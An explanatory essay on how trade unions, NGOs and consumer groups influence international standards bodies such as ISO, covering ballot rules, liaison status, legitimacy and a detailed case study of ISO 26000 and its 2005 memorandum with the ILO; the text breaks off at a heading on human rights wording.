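# How civil society influences international standards bodies, and the limits of those bodies' legitimacy

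## How international standards are made and why standards bodies need to be accepted

An international standard is a document in which experts from many countries agree on one way of doing something, such as the dimensions of a screw thread, the test a helmet must pass, or the steps by which a company checks the quality of its work. The best-known publisher is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental association in Geneva that began work in 1947 and has since issued more than 25,000 standards. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as the British Standards Institution or Germany's DIN. Some are private associations and others are government agencies. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards for electrical equipment, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency,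 does so for telecommunications. Europe also has regional bodies, chiefly CEN and, for electrical goods, CENELEC.

For its first four decades, ISO wrote standards almost entirely for physical things and ways of testing them. In 1987 it published ISO 9001, on how an organisation should manage quality, and it has since covered environmental management, social responsibility, workplace safety and, with IEC, artificial intelligence (AI). These standards affect people beyond the organisations that buy them, so trade unions, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and consumer groups ("civil society") have tried to shape them. These groups hold few seats in ISO's committees and no votes of their own, but they have sometimes changed, delayed or stopped a text. Understanding how they did so requires some knowledge of ISO's procedure and of why an organisation that publishes voluntary documents depends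 so heavily on the goodwill of outsiders.

### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that supplies rules or guidelines for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi use the same definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, for which they interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, and they sort standards by the problem each one solves. Some make things compatible, as a common rail gauge does, and companies adopt these with little prompting because they benefit. Others are meant to limit harm to outsiders, such as pollution, and companies usually need pressure from the law, their reputation or their customers to adopt them.

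ISO has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. The pressure to follow its standards comes from other people, who use them for their own purposes.

The simplest way to make a voluntary standard binding is to put it in a contract. A buyer writes into the purchase order that the supplier must meet ISO 9001, and from then on a supplier who ignores the standard is in breach. City councils and ministries do the same in their tenders. ISO does not issue certificates itself, so the supplier pays an outside firm to audit it and certify that it complies. Roberts and Ziosi cite work on a "New Walmart Effect", in which a dominant buyer's demand for certificates changes the conduct of firms further up its supply chain. In 2023, more than 500,000 sites held certificates for ISO 45001, the workplace safety standard, according to industriAll Europe's *Trade unions in standardisation-setting* (2025), a policy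 brief from the European federation of manufacturing unions. A supplier whose main customer insists on such a certificate has little choice but to get one.

Legislators can also make a voluntary standard effectively binding by citing it in a statute, for example by requiring scaffolding to meet a named standard. The European Union prefers to keep standards voluntary. A product that follows a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with EU law. Manufacturers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show for themselves that their products comply.

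Trade law also gives governments reasons to use international standards. Article 2.4 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which came into force with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, requires governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, or the relevant parts of them, where these exist or are nearly finished. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows an international standard and serves a listed purpose, such as health or safety, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that complains must rebut that presumption. A government that departs from the standard does not get this presumption and must justify its rule if another member asks.

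The duty has an exception for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aim, and Roberts and Ziosi consider it broad enough that national rules diverge in practice. The agreement also deals with products and how they are made, so it is much less certain to cover a rule about how an employer treats staff than a rule about helmets. According to Du's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, Article 4 obliges states to make their central government standards bodies accept a code of good practice, and to take reasonable measures so that non-governmental bodies accept it too. Under the code, national standards writers should base their standards on international ones.

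In 2000, the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade set out six principles for deciding which standards count as international, including transparency, openness and consensus. Openness here means only that relevant bodies from all WTO member countries must be able to take part, so a standards body can meet this principle without involving any workers or consumers.

### One standard from proposal to publication

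The procedure is in a rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1*. The 21st edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the first common text for both organisations. It took effect on 5 October 2026, a date ISO (2026) had announced to its committees in a letter that May. Earlier editions applied to disputes before that date. They had the same rule for the final ballots, but other details have changed.

A national body might propose a standard on how companies should organise night work, in a field that already has a committee. Each country chooses whether to be a participating member (P-member) of the committee, which must vote and contribute, or an observing member (O-member), which receives the papers and may comment. The P-members have twelve weeks to vote on the proposal, which the chair can cut to eight. To pass, it needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, and at least four or five of those in favour,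 depending on the committee's size, must promise experts to do the work. A country that votes no must give a written reason, but the committee's secretariat may not judge whether the reason is a good one.

A working group of experts then writes the working draft. P-members appoint the experts, as do certain outside organisations with liaison status, which can take part but not vote. The experts act in a personal capacity and decide by consensus rather than by national vote. An expert from a union can argue over every sentence at this stage, before any government or national body has committed itself to the wording.

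When the group is satisfied with the text, it goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. Members have eight weeks to comment, or up to sixteen if the chair allows it, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then decides, normally without a vote, whether there is consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides case by case whose interests count as concerned and whether opposition is sustained. It must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but may then record it and proceed. The opponents can appeal. If the chair doubts whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter.

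The next stage is the enquiry draft, which ISO calls a draft international standard. All of ISO's national members, including those that took no part in the committee, have twelve weeks to vote on it. If the draft passes without technical changes, ISO publishes it. If the committee makes technical changes, it normally sends out a final draft, with the wording frozen, for a second ballot of six weeks under the same rule. ISO's central office cancels a project that has not reached the final ballot after 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

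In both ballots, at least two-thirds of the votes from P-members must be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against, not counting abstentions. Suppose 40 countries vote on the night-work draft, 30 of them P-members. The P-members vote 21 to 9 in favour, or 70 per cent, which meets the two-thirds requirement. The other ten vote eight to two in favour. The draft still fails, because 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5 per cent, are against. It would have passed if one of the eleven had voted yes, bringing the votes against to exactly a quarter, or if two had abstained, bringing them to 9 out of 38 (23.7 per cent).

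A minority of votes can stop a standard, and abstentions shrink the total against which that minority is measured. At these late ballots, a no vote counts only if technical comments come with it. The objection that night work is a matter for labour law, and that ISO should leave it alone, is hard to present as a technical comment. If a national body's reasons are not clearly technical, the committee's secretary discusses this with it within two weeks, and any disagreement goes to ISO's technical management board, which supervises the committees. At the proposal ballot, opponents need more votes, over a third of the P-members voting, but they can give any reason. An objection to the subject itself therefore fits best at that first ballot, when few people outside the committee have heard of the project.

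### Who gets into the room

Each country decides its vote through a mirror committee, a national group that follows the work of the international committee. German unions and British consumer groups, for example, can sit on their countries' mirror committees alongside companies, test laboratories and officials. The committee works out one national position and the national body casts one vote, so the international ballot does not record minority views that were left out of that position. ISO and IEC make national bodies responsible for taking account of all relevant interests in their country, but each body chooses its delegates under its own rules. Every full ISO member has one vote, although ISO's membership manual ties the membership fee to the country's national income, exports and imports.

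Organisations that span countries, such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the International Trade Union Confederation, cannot vote in this system because they are not national standards bodies. They can take part as liaison organisations instead. An organisation in category A receives the committee's documents, attends its meetings, sends experts to its working groups and may propose new standards. Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that only want to follow the work, and category C gives access to a single working group. Committees must treat comments from category A and B liaisons like those of national bodies, and must seek "the full and, if possible, formal backing" of these organisations for drafts that concern them. An organisation can therefore withhold its backing, but under the rules, committees should not assume that a refusal amounts to sustained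 opposition.

An organisation that wants liaison status must apply to each committee separately, and two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve. *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025) reports that some ISO and IEC committees turned down ECOS, ETUC and an association of small firms. ECOS, an environmental NGO that specialises in standards, led the report for a forum that advises the European Commission, and its partners included the other two groups and the consumer organisation ANEC. There is no deadline for handling an application, so a delay can make the applicant miss the round of comments for which it wanted to join. In January 2025 ETUC had 14 liaisons with ISO and none with IEC, while ECOS had 38 with ISO and 13 with IEC. These groups have an interest in the complaint, but CEN and CENELEC also supported the work, and the counts come from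 the ISO and IEC websites.

Lack of money excludes more groups than voting rules do, or at least excludes them earlier. Companies pay their engineers to sit on committees as an investment, because the standard will shape a market they sell in. A union or an NGO has no sales from which to recover the expense. For each committee that matters to its members, it must fund the salary of someone who can follow a technical text for three years and travel to meetings that may be on another continent. It may also need access to other standards the draft cites. European bodies now give the main civil society groups free online access to such standards, but ECOS notes that this does not cover international standards, even those adopted in Europe.

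Europe adopts many international standards. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN can develop a text once and vote on it in both organisations, with either one leading the work. The Frankfurt Agreement links IEC and CENELEC in a similar way. By June 2023, about 34 per cent of CEN's standards had come from ISO and 74 per cent of CENELEC's from IEC. When CEN adopts a text, its national members must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any others that conflict with it, which is why ISO 45001 appears in European catalogues as EN ISO 45001.

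Civil society groups lose some of their rights when work moves from CEN to ISO. A 2012 EU regulation gives ETUC, ECOS, ANEC and the small firms' association a place in European standards work. They have a right to join CEN's committees and working groups, and CEN lets them record a formal opinion on a draft but not vote on it. The Vienna Agreement is a private contract and does not extend these rights to ISO. When ISO takes the lead, the European groups can still comment during the European enquiry, but they cannot attend the ISO meetings that deal with the comments unless they have a liaison there. By the time the text reaches a European committee, the countries have usually agreed on it.

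### Why unions prefer the ILO

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency founded in 1919, gives unions a much larger role. It is tripartite, meaning that governments, employers and workers run it together. Each of its 187 member states sends four delegates to the annual International Labour Conference, two for the government, one for the employers and one for the workers. Delegates vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against the government of the same country. The government must choose its country's worker delegate in agreement with the most representative unions. The conference needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a convention, which is a treaty open to ratification. If everybody votes, the workers hold a quarter of the votes and can block a convention if slightly more than one in six government delegates join them.

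On a committee with ten or twenty kinds of stakeholder, each with equal weight, labour's share falls to a tenth or a twentieth, and the other places go to consultants, certification firms, academics and so on. The objection is also that employers and unions bargain with each other and then have to live with the result, whereas a consultant who helps write a rule on night work will not have to work under it.

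industriAll Europe takes the argument to its conclusion: standards should deal with technical matters only, and social questions belong in collective bargaining, in legislation and at the ILO. Its reasons are that bodies built for product quality and efficiency often have no worker representatives, and that a single global text may ignore protections which workers in one country have won. The position has a weak spot, which the same brief contains. All standards, it notes, affect workers, since they define the machines and processes people work with. If that is right, no clean line separates technical from social, and unions have to sit in the committees even for subjects that they would rather keep out of them. In practice they do both.

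The ILO does not suit everyone in civil society either. NGOs have no delegates there, so an environmental or human rights group that helped to move a subject from ISO to the ILO would give up its working group seat and could only observe. An ILO convention also binds only the states that ratify it. Companies cannot be certified for following one, and certification is a large part of why ISO standards attract businesses and worry unions.

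### Legitimacy, and why a bolt needs less of it

A standards body that cannot compel people to follow its standards has to persuade them, so it needs legitimacy, which is their belief that it has the right to set the rule in question. That belief can be strong for one subject and absent for another. One source of legitimacy is expertise, meaning that the people who wrote the standard know the field. Another is fair procedure, which means that outsiders had notice of the work, received answers to their comments and could appeal. Representation is a separate source, because a committee can follow every rule and still include nobody from the group that will bear the consequences. People also trust a body whose earlier standards worked.

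The people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed credited ISO, IEC and ITU with a strong reputation, robust processes, broad international representation and a record of influential standards. They also saw problems with participation and with subjects that involve value judgements. These views are compatible because "international representation" here means representation of countries. A committee with delegates from forty states may still consist mostly of people from industry. Because some interviewees write standards for a living and could be expected to speak well of the system, the researchers also sought out people who only use standards or who work for rival organisations.

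Almost everyone gains if bolts, for example, come in agreed sizes, and the choice of sizes matters much less than the agreement. Buyers can check a bolt with a gauge, and if the committee chose badly, manufacturers will notice and use something else. Expertise and results are enough for people to accept the standard, and hardly anyone asks who was on the committee. Some people still lose, such as the owner of a factory that has to retool because another country's thread became the norm, but that owner will have had a good chance of a seat on a mirror committee.

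A rule on working conditions differs from a technical standard in almost every respect. How many night shifts in a row are acceptable is partly a question for doctors, but somebody still has to decide how much fatigue is worth how much output, and employers and workers have opposing interests in that decision. No measurement can show whether the answer is right. The employer decides whether to adopt the standard, perhaps at a customer's request, and the worker has no say in that choice. Parliaments already pass labour law, unions bargain, and the ILO has a mandate from governments, so a new international standard can look like a way round all of them. Because expertise does not settle these questions, people ask who was on the committee and whom they represented.

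A standards body's legitimacy gap is the difference between the acceptance it needs to set standards on a subject and the acceptance it has. The gap matters to ISO because governments may decline to refer to a contested standard, unions can tell their members and the press that the certificate is worthless, and companies have little use for a certificate that causes a dispute with their workforce. ISO can try to close the gap by changing its procedure and inviting more groups to take part. It can also seek the backing of an organisation that is already accepted, and for labour questions the obvious choice is the ILO. Stepan Wood, a legal scholar, calls such an organisation a booster. The booster can set conditions for its support, and unions have some say over the ILO's conditions because workers' delegates help to govern it. Wood calls this a triadic strategy.

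## ISO 26000: how unions used the ILO to shape a standard on social responsibility

In November 2010 ISO published ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility for any kind of organisation. It covers seven subjects, including human rights, labour practices and the environment, and governments had already written treaties on most of them. Unions first opposed the project, then joined it with few seats and no vote. The final text has a chapter on labour. Wood (2018), in *Interactive Strategies for Advancing Marginalized Actors in Transnational Governance Contests*, judges the guide's protection for workers remarkably wide and strong compared with other leading codes on social responsibility. Wood developed the idea of the triadic strategy from this case.

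### How ISO came to write about social responsibility

In 1996 a Swiss NGO, Bread for All, suggested a series of ISO standards on social management, but ISO did not endorse the idea. In the late 1990s an American research institute, the Council for Economic Priorities, launched SA8000, a standard for employers that drew on ILO conventions, copied the format of ISO's management system standards and offered certification. Companies were also writing codes of conduct, and auditing firms saw a market in checking compliance with them.

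This history comes from *Private Standardization in Public International Lawmaking* (Diller 2012), a detailed account of how ISO 26000 came about. Diller was the ILO's deputy legal adviser and wrote in a personal capacity. Diller's sympathies are with public lawmaking, but most of the article's facts come from ISO's own working documents, which ISO, unusually, put online.

In 2001 ISO reported that consumers were worried about the "social integrity" of companies in world markets, and its committee on consumer policy began a feasibility study. In 2004 an ISO advisory group recommended developing a standard. Its main condition was that ISO recognise that it had no authority or legitimacy to set social obligations, which governments and intergovernmental organisations properly define. The environmental group WWF dissented, partly because it could not see what ISO would add to existing schemes.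 The advisers also widened the subject from companies to all organisations, ostensibly to stop NGOs from using the standard to hold business to account.

In June 2004 ISO's technical management board accepted these conditions as a package. It decided that ISO would stay away from issues that only political processes can resolve, and would seek an agreement with the ILO on how the two would cooperate. ISO's *New work item proposal* (2004), sent to the national bodies that October, called for a guidance document that used "should" throughout and was not meant for third-party certification, regulation or contracts. Of the 37 participating members that replied, 29 voted yes and four voted no. In their replies, the national bodies of Canada, Germany, Russia and the United States expressly recognised a need for closer coordination with the ILO.

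### Why unions opposed the project and then joined it

The unions always thought ISO was the wrong place to deal with social responsibility. Even when the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) supported the finished text in September 2010, it told ISO that the drafting process had serious flaws and did not suit questions of public policy, which it said belong in democratic and representative politics. ITUC added in its public statement that only the ILO has a mandate to set international standards for the world of work.

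There was also a practical danger, which Diller illustrates with child labour. If a private standard set the minimum working age below the one in international treaties, it would strengthen the motive to hire underage workers, whereas a higher age might improve practice. Given who usually sits on ISO committees, unions had little reason to expect the higher age, and an employer who followed the lower one could cite a text from a respected publisher.

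A union boycott would not have stopped the project, because ISO's members had approved it by seven to one and unions had no vote. It would have left other people to write the chapter on labour. Wood describes labour as joining "in a defensive posture". By early 2005 joining was also less risky than a year earlier, since ISO had ruled out certification, at least on paper, and the agreement with the ILO was nearly ready.

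### Six categories of expert

ISO gave the work to a working group that reported directly to the technical management board. The national bodies of Brazil and Sweden ran it together, because ISO wanted to pair a developing country with a developed one. The chair came from the Brazilian pulp company Suzano and the vice-chair from Volvo Cars.

Each country could nominate up to six experts, ideally one each from industry, government, labour, consumers, NGOs, and a mixed group for services, support, research and others. Liaison organisations could send two people each. In *ISO 26000*, Webb (2012) counts 450 experts and 210 observers from 99 countries, and 42 liaison organisations. Webb, who regards the standard as a breakthrough, took part in the process as a representative of the UN Global Compact, a UN scheme of voluntary principles for companies.

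ISO limited the size of each country's delegation but set no number for each category across the whole group, so the six categories had equal standing but very unequal numbers. If 99 countries had each filled all six places, they would have sent 594 experts, but many places stayed empty, often including labour's. Wood writes that labour was "vastly outnumbered". Diller found that trade unions in particular were also missing throughout the national mirror committees. When the working group surveyed its experts about these committees, only one of the 43 people who replied, from 33 countries, came from labour. A trust fund, paid for by a few governments and by companies such as Novo Nordisk, Petrobras and Sony, helped underrepresented groups take part.

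The rules did protect unions in one way, by making it hard for a national body to fill the labour seat with a personnel manager. ISO took its definition of "labour" from ILO Convention 135, on workers' representatives, and told national bodies to consult ITUC or the ILO if they were unsure who qualified. The same guidance excluded firms that sell certification and related consulting, because they had a conflict of interest. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE) complained, however, that national bodies had often picked experts with little or no consultation of the groups they were supposed to represent, and that the experts did not have to belong to those groups.

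### How the group judged consensus

The working group decided by consensus, as all ISO working groups do, but it added rules for applying ISO's usual definition. Experts could register sustained opposition only at the meeting where the decision was made, and the secretariat recorded it in the minutes. To judge whether the opponents were an important part of the interests concerned, the chair had to consider their stakeholder categories and whether they came from developed or developing countries.

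The group's rules made labour's small numbers less of a handicap. If twenty union experts in a room of 400 had objected to a paragraph, they would have been only five per cent of those present. But under the rules they would have counted as a whole category in opposition, and a chair would have had trouble recording that as consensus.

ISO asked mirror committees to weigh positions in the same way, by counting the groups for and against. Each national body also had to list the stakeholder categories that helped form its position, explain any absences, and pass on any group's substantive objections, which an ordinary ISO ballot leaves out. Atler (2011) calls the method "double-consensus" because ISO sought agreement among both stakeholders and countries.

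The chair still had a lot of discretion, since ISO never defined what made an issue "substantial". A smaller drafting task force did much of the selection, merging the subject teams' texts and responding to comments. The committee draft alone drew about 3,400 comments, and participants often complained that they could not see why the task force had accepted some and rejected others.

### The memorandum of March 2005, clause by clause

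The ILO and ISO signed a memorandum of understanding on 4 March 2005, three days before the working group first met in Salvador, Brazil. The memorandum's preamble states that governments and intergovernmental organisations set and supervise obligations in this field, together with employers' and workers' organisations.

Under Article 1, the agreement's purpose is to make everything ISO does on social responsibility consistent with international labour standards. The article makes the ILO's cooperation conditional on ISO's respect for all of Article 2. The agreement covers drafting the standard, promoting it, supporting its use and later revising it.

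Article 2 contains the main commitments. Any ISO standard on social responsibility that touches on ILO matters must be "fully consistent" with the object and purpose of ILO standards, as the ILO's own bodies interpret them, and must not detract from them. The choice of interpreter matters, because ISO could not adopt its own reading of a convention and call the result consistent. The article then sets out how ISO should meet this commitment at each stage:

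- Before a text went round the working group or its task groups, the ILO and ISO had to identify the parts that touched on ILO matters, and the ILO could comment on them.
- Before ISO sent out a committee draft, an enquiry draft or a final draft, it had to ask for the ILO's full and formal backing of those parts.
- If the ILO withheld its backing, ISO had to send the ILO's comments, along with the draft, to all full members, to the liaison organisations and to the technical management board before the vote.

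Article 2 also gives ILO standards precedence if a dispute arises while ISO is writing, promoting or reviewing its standard. They take precedence over any private scheme that ISO works with on the subject as well. ISO must avoid ILO matters that only representative political or legal processes should settle, and the two organisations decide together which matters those are.

Articles 3 and 4 provide for information exchange and regular consultation. Article 5 gives the ILO full participation in the working group and all its subgroups. If the ILO asks, the article also allows tripartite participation, so that union and employer representatives can take part through the ILO as well as through their national bodies. Under Article 6, ISO must treat ILO instruments as the most authoritative source on labour questions and as the minimum for the standard's recommendations. Article 7 extends the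 arrangement to any later ISO work on social responsibility. Article 8 allows the heads of both organisations to agree working arrangements.

The last two articles show how limited the agreement was. Under Article 9, the ILO's participation does not imply endorsement of the standard. Under Article 10, the two sides settle disputes through informal talks, and either can leave with 90 days' written notice. The ILO had no veto and no recourse to a court, but it could tell ISO's voting members that it objected, and it could withdraw.

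Other organisations wanted the same terms as the ILO. The Global Compact reached an agreement with ISO in 2006, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, did so in 2008. Both agreements promised consistency with the organisations' principles, but neither required ISO to circulate the organisations' objections before the final vote. The Global Compact and the OECD also gave ISO a place in their procedures for developing instruments, which the ILO did not.

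### How an objection would travel

Suppose the team drafting the labour chapter wrote that organisations may employ thirteen-year-olds full time where local custom allows it. The ILO's Convention 138 sets a general minimum age of 15, but temporarily allows 14 in some developing countries. Before the text went to the task group, the ILO and ISO would identify the sentence as an ILO matter, and the ILO would point out the conflict. The dispute would probably end there, because the memorandum makes ILO standards the minimum and gives them precedence.

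If the drafters kept the sentence, ISO would have to ask for the ILO's backing before it sent out the committee draft, and the ILO would refuse. ISO could still send the draft, but every national body would receive the ILO's objection with it. A mirror committee that included someone from the labour ministry would have to decide whether to support a text that, according to the ILO, breached a convention its own country might have ratified. ISO would have to ask again at the enquiry and final drafts. Under ISO's normal rules, comments from an organisation with only liaison status would have gone to the technical management board after the members had voted.

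That difference could have decided the result. In the ballot on the enquiry draft, reported in February 2010, 79 per cent of participating members voted in favour, well above the required two-thirds. But 18 of the 78 votes from all members, or 23 per cent, were against, and the limit was 25 per cent. The draft would have failed if an ILO objection sent with the ballot had persuaded two countries to switch from yes to no. Most of the opposition had nothing to do with labour. Arab states voted against almost as a bloc, and some governments feared effects on trade. Germany and the United Kingdom abstained.

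The ILO used the procedure once at the end, and its comments were mild. When ISO asked for its backing of the final draft in 2010, the ILO replied that the labour provisions did "not appear to conflict with international labor standards as currently understood and applied". For the period after publication, it wanted firm arrangements to keep the standard consistent with ILO standards. It also urged national bodies to consult their labour ministries when they translated ILO terms, because ISO does not check national translations. ISO sent these comments to all its members with the draft. In the final vote, 93 per cent of participating members were in favour, and only five countries voted no, including India and the United States.

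The strongest clause in the memorandum was never really tested, because no final draft went out with a hostile ILO comment. If the clause affected the text, it was because drafters wrote to avoid objections they expected from the ILO, and the published record does not show how often they did so.

### Wood's triadic strategy

Wood's explanation starts from ISO's weakness as a regulator. ISO wanted to set a standard on social responsibility but had too little legitimacy in the field and lacked other resources that a rule-maker needs. Schmidt (2018), in *ISO 26000*, similarly concludes that ISO was a technical and mainly industry-based organisation that needed the legitimacy and expertise of the ILO, the UN and the OECD.

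A regulator in this position has to make concessions to somebody, but not to everyone. Wood argues that organised labour, a weak group, probably would not have got ISO to meet its demands on its own. Few union representatives took part, and ISO could have published a standard that unions disliked as long as enough other people accepted it.

The third party is the booster, here the ILO. ISO needed the ILO far more than the ILO needed ISO, so the ILO was able to make the memorandum a condition of its support.

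The strategy works because ISO wants the ILO's support to make the standard more acceptable, and unions can use the ILO to make their demands harder to refuse. A union expert who says that a sentence is bad for workers is giving one opinion among 450. If the same expert can say that the sentence conflicts with an ILO convention, ISO has a reason to give in, because refusing would put at risk the ILO support it worked hard to obtain.

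A weak group can gain influence through a stronger organization only where its demands overlap with what that organization is willing to defend. The ILO's office serves employers as well as workers, so it could insist on conventions that both sides had negotiated, but it could not press for demands that only unions supported.

### What unions did, and what they got for free

Wood distinguishes "leveraging", in which labour actively used ISO's dependence on the ILO, from "coasting", in which labour benefited from that dependence without having to act on it. The distinction matters to any other group hoping to copy the approach, because a group without a body like the ILO cannot coast.

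Unions got much of what they wanted with little effort of their own. ISO's advisers and its technical management board had made cooperation with the ILO a condition of the project before the working group existed. The ILO's conventions came from decades of bargaining outside ISO, and ILO officials would have defended them whatever the unions did, since that is their job.

Unions also acted directly. In September 2005 the working group had to settle the design specification, an outline that fixed the scope and structure of the standard. The small group that handled comments on the outline decided several important questions of scope and substance, and its leaders included an ILO official, a union representative and an employers' representative. Everyone else worked within that outline for the rest of the project.

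The clearest example of unions using the ILO as leverage came at the end. In its comments on the final draft, ITUC supported the text but insisted that the ILO have an authoritative advisory role on every labour question that arose when people promoted or used the standard. The ILO asked for similar assurances, and ISO accepted the role in its post-publication guidelines. A weak group can easily ask for more power for its ally, and a regulator that has advertised the ally's involvement will find it hard to refuse.

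The two categories overlap because workers' delegates help govern the ILO. The ILO officials who negotiated tough terms with ISO in early 2005 were partly answerable to the unions that benefited. Those terms may have resulted from the unions' earlier work within the ILO.

### What labour won

The chapter on labour practices covers employment relationships, conditions of work and social protection, social dialogue, health and safety, and training. It applies to subcontracted work as well as to an organisation's own staff. ITUC called it "a comprehensive distillation of responsible labour practices" consistent with ILO standards. PSI, the global federation of public service unions, later wrote that the outcome had satisfied the ILO's conditions.

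Most of this was not new. A decade later, ILO (2020) attributed the credibility of ISO 26000 to the fact that nearly all its content comes from instruments that representative processes had already produced. Labour's existing rules, which are addressed primarily to governments, now appeared with their meaning intact in a document addressed directly to companies. This was a success for labour, which had joined to prevent damage.

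ISO 26000 offers guidance and sets no requirements. *Developing the future ISO SR 26000 Standard* (2007), a briefing published during the drafting by SOMO, a Dutch research group that monitors multinationals, explained that this distinguishes it from ISO 9001 and the environmental standard ISO 14001, which companies use to obtain certificates. The published text states that it is "not intended or appropriate for certification purposes" and that any offer to certify against it is misuse. Governments also secured a disclaimer that ISO 26000 does not count as an international standard for the purpose of showing that a measure complies with WTO obligations. A government therefore cannot use it to claim the presumption of compliance under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade.

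Because ISO 26000 does not allow certification, companies cannot use a certificate to answer a union's complaints about working conditions, but nobody checks whether a company that claims to follow the guidance does so. The ban also left room for certifiable national standards, because ISO controls only its own text and not what national bodies write. In 2010 the IOE reported that the Danish standards body was preparing a national standard, based on ISO 26000, that companies could certify against. The International Accreditation Forum, whose members approve certification firms, resolved that November that there would be no accredited certification to ISO 26000 itself.

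Labour and the ILO did not get everything the memorandum seemed to promise. The final text does not clearly separate instruments that governments have adopted from codes that private groups wrote for themselves, although the ILO had pressed for that distinction. An annex lists voluntary schemes, whose supporters competed to have them included. India's national body appealed against the annex and lost. The ILO also had to accept a restrictive licence to use the standard with its own members, because ISO holds the copyright on the text, even though it consists largely of rules written by others.

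According to ISO (2013), at least 60 countries had adopted the standard and 20 more were considering it. The figures come from a survey by the group ISO set up to follow the standard after publication. They count national standards bodies that adopted the text, so they are weak evidence of how many employers changed anything.

### Other explanations

Wood's account competes with at least three simpler ones, and each of them explains part of the result.

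Employers also opposed certification, which probably explains the ban better than the triadic strategy does. The IOE withheld its full backing from the final draft, partly because national standards bodies were pushing for certification, which it thought would replace careful judgement with an empty badge. The timing also counts against crediting unions, because ISO's proposal had excluded certification in October 2004, five months before the memorandum and before labour had any experts in the working group. Unions may have helped defend the ban later, but the largest business organisation in the process was on their side, and the firms that would have profited from certificates could not serve as experts.

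Employers' interests explain the labour chapter less well, since a company that wanted light obligations would have preferred a thin chapter or none. But employers also sit in the ILO and had helped negotiate its conventions, so a chapter that repeated those conventions was easier for them to accept than one that consultants and NGOs might have invented. The ILO in a sense amplified employers' influence too, which may be why the strong labour provisions met so little business resistance.

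The effect of the unions' skill is harder to assess. Their experts knew ILO law and how to negotiate, and a clumsy delegation could have wasted the memorandum. But skill alone rarely makes up for a lack of numbers and votes. A useful test would be whether unions did better on paragraphs where the ILO had a clear convention than on paragraphs where it had none. Wood's study follows a single process, so its claim that labour would probably have failed on its own is a judgement, with no comparison case to test it.

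The third rival explanation is that the special procedure would have helped any group that ISO treated as one of six equal categories, and that labour might have done well with or without the ILO. The procedure clearly helped labour, and it let consumers and NGOs block weak text in the same way. The closest comparison is the human rights chapter, where a UN envoy supported NGOs. But the procedure gave labour only a hearing and a right to object, and the chair decided how much an objection counted. Labour also needed the memorandum to win on substance, because it set an agreed minimum that drafters could not go below without a dispute between two international organisations.

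The Arab states, which objected to a passage on discrimination by sexual orientation, had no organization like the ILO backing them. After the enquiry ballot came close to failing, the drafters changed the passage, and seven Arab countries switched to yes in the final vote. National bodies could get changes by threatening to cast the quarter of votes needed to defeat a draft. The ILO gave unions, which had no votes, another way to influence the text.

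Both the procedure and the memorandum came from the conditions that ISO's advisers set in 2004, when ISO was least sure that its work on social responsibility would be welcome. ISO did not intend to make either a regular practice. In 2007, while ISO 26000 was still being drafted, ISO adopted principles for standards that touch on public policy. Diller interprets them as a return to ISO's fixed procedures and a way to discourage special arrangements like the one with the ILO.

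## ISO 26000: how NGOs and a UN envoy changed the text on human rights

The unions working on ISO 26000 had the ILO's support from the first meeting, but the NGOs working on its human rights chapter had no comparable partner when drafting began in 2005. They gained one in 2008, when John Ruggie, a Harvard professor and then the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, published a framework from which the drafters took much of their text.

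Sandra Atler, a Swedish lawyer, was an NGO expert in the working group from 2005 to 2010. She chaired its task force on human rights for several years and represented NGOs in the drafting team. In 2011 she went through every draft to trace where the wording on human rights came from. Her account is detailed, but she was judging work she had led, and her publisher was Harvard's Kennedy School, where Ruggie taught.

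### What NGO experts wanted, and how few they were

Two NGO participants set out their aims in a briefing that SOMO published in March 2007. They wanted responsibility to extend to a company's suppliers and to others it could influence. They also wanted step-by-step advice on applying the standard, which some industry experts strongly opposed because it would resemble a management system standard. Many NGOs outside the process doubted it was worth joining. They thought that a text for all organisations, including churches and universities, distracted from the harm companies do, and that governments were using voluntary guidance to avoid making binding rules. The two participants replied that ISO was a trusted publisher and would be repeating existing norms, which might help people press their governments for regulation. They added that NGOs could publicly refuse to support the standard if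 it disappointed them.

In January 2007 the working group had 355 experts, and NGOs, unions and consumer groups were underrepresented. Amnesty's UK section was the only human rights NGO with a strong presence. At the Sydney meeting that month, most NGO experts joined the group drafting the chapter on human rights, labour and other issues, which weakened the group writing the general principles. Meetings were in English without interpreters, which made it harder for the many NGO experts from Latin America, among others, to take part.

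Funding also limited the NGOs' participation. The working group met eight times, on five continents. Halina Ward, who represented a research institute, the International Institute for Environment and Development, missed two of the meetings. She left the institute's staff in 2008 but could continue in the working group because the institute kept supporting her. Ward (2011) also records in *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility* that several UN agencies, including the World Health Organization, dropped out as their priorities or funding changed.

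The group's way of working partly made up for this. Hundreds of people could not draft together, so the plenary passed each dispute to a small group and then debated its proposal. Ward noticed that people who had worked hard on a compromise often defended it in the plenary, even though it was not what they had first wanted. One NGO expert in a small group could therefore achieve more than several could in the plenary. The drafting task force, set up in November 2007, had only 24 members, and Atler's positions gave NGOs more say over the human rights chapter than their numbers alone would have.

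### The wording before and after April 2008

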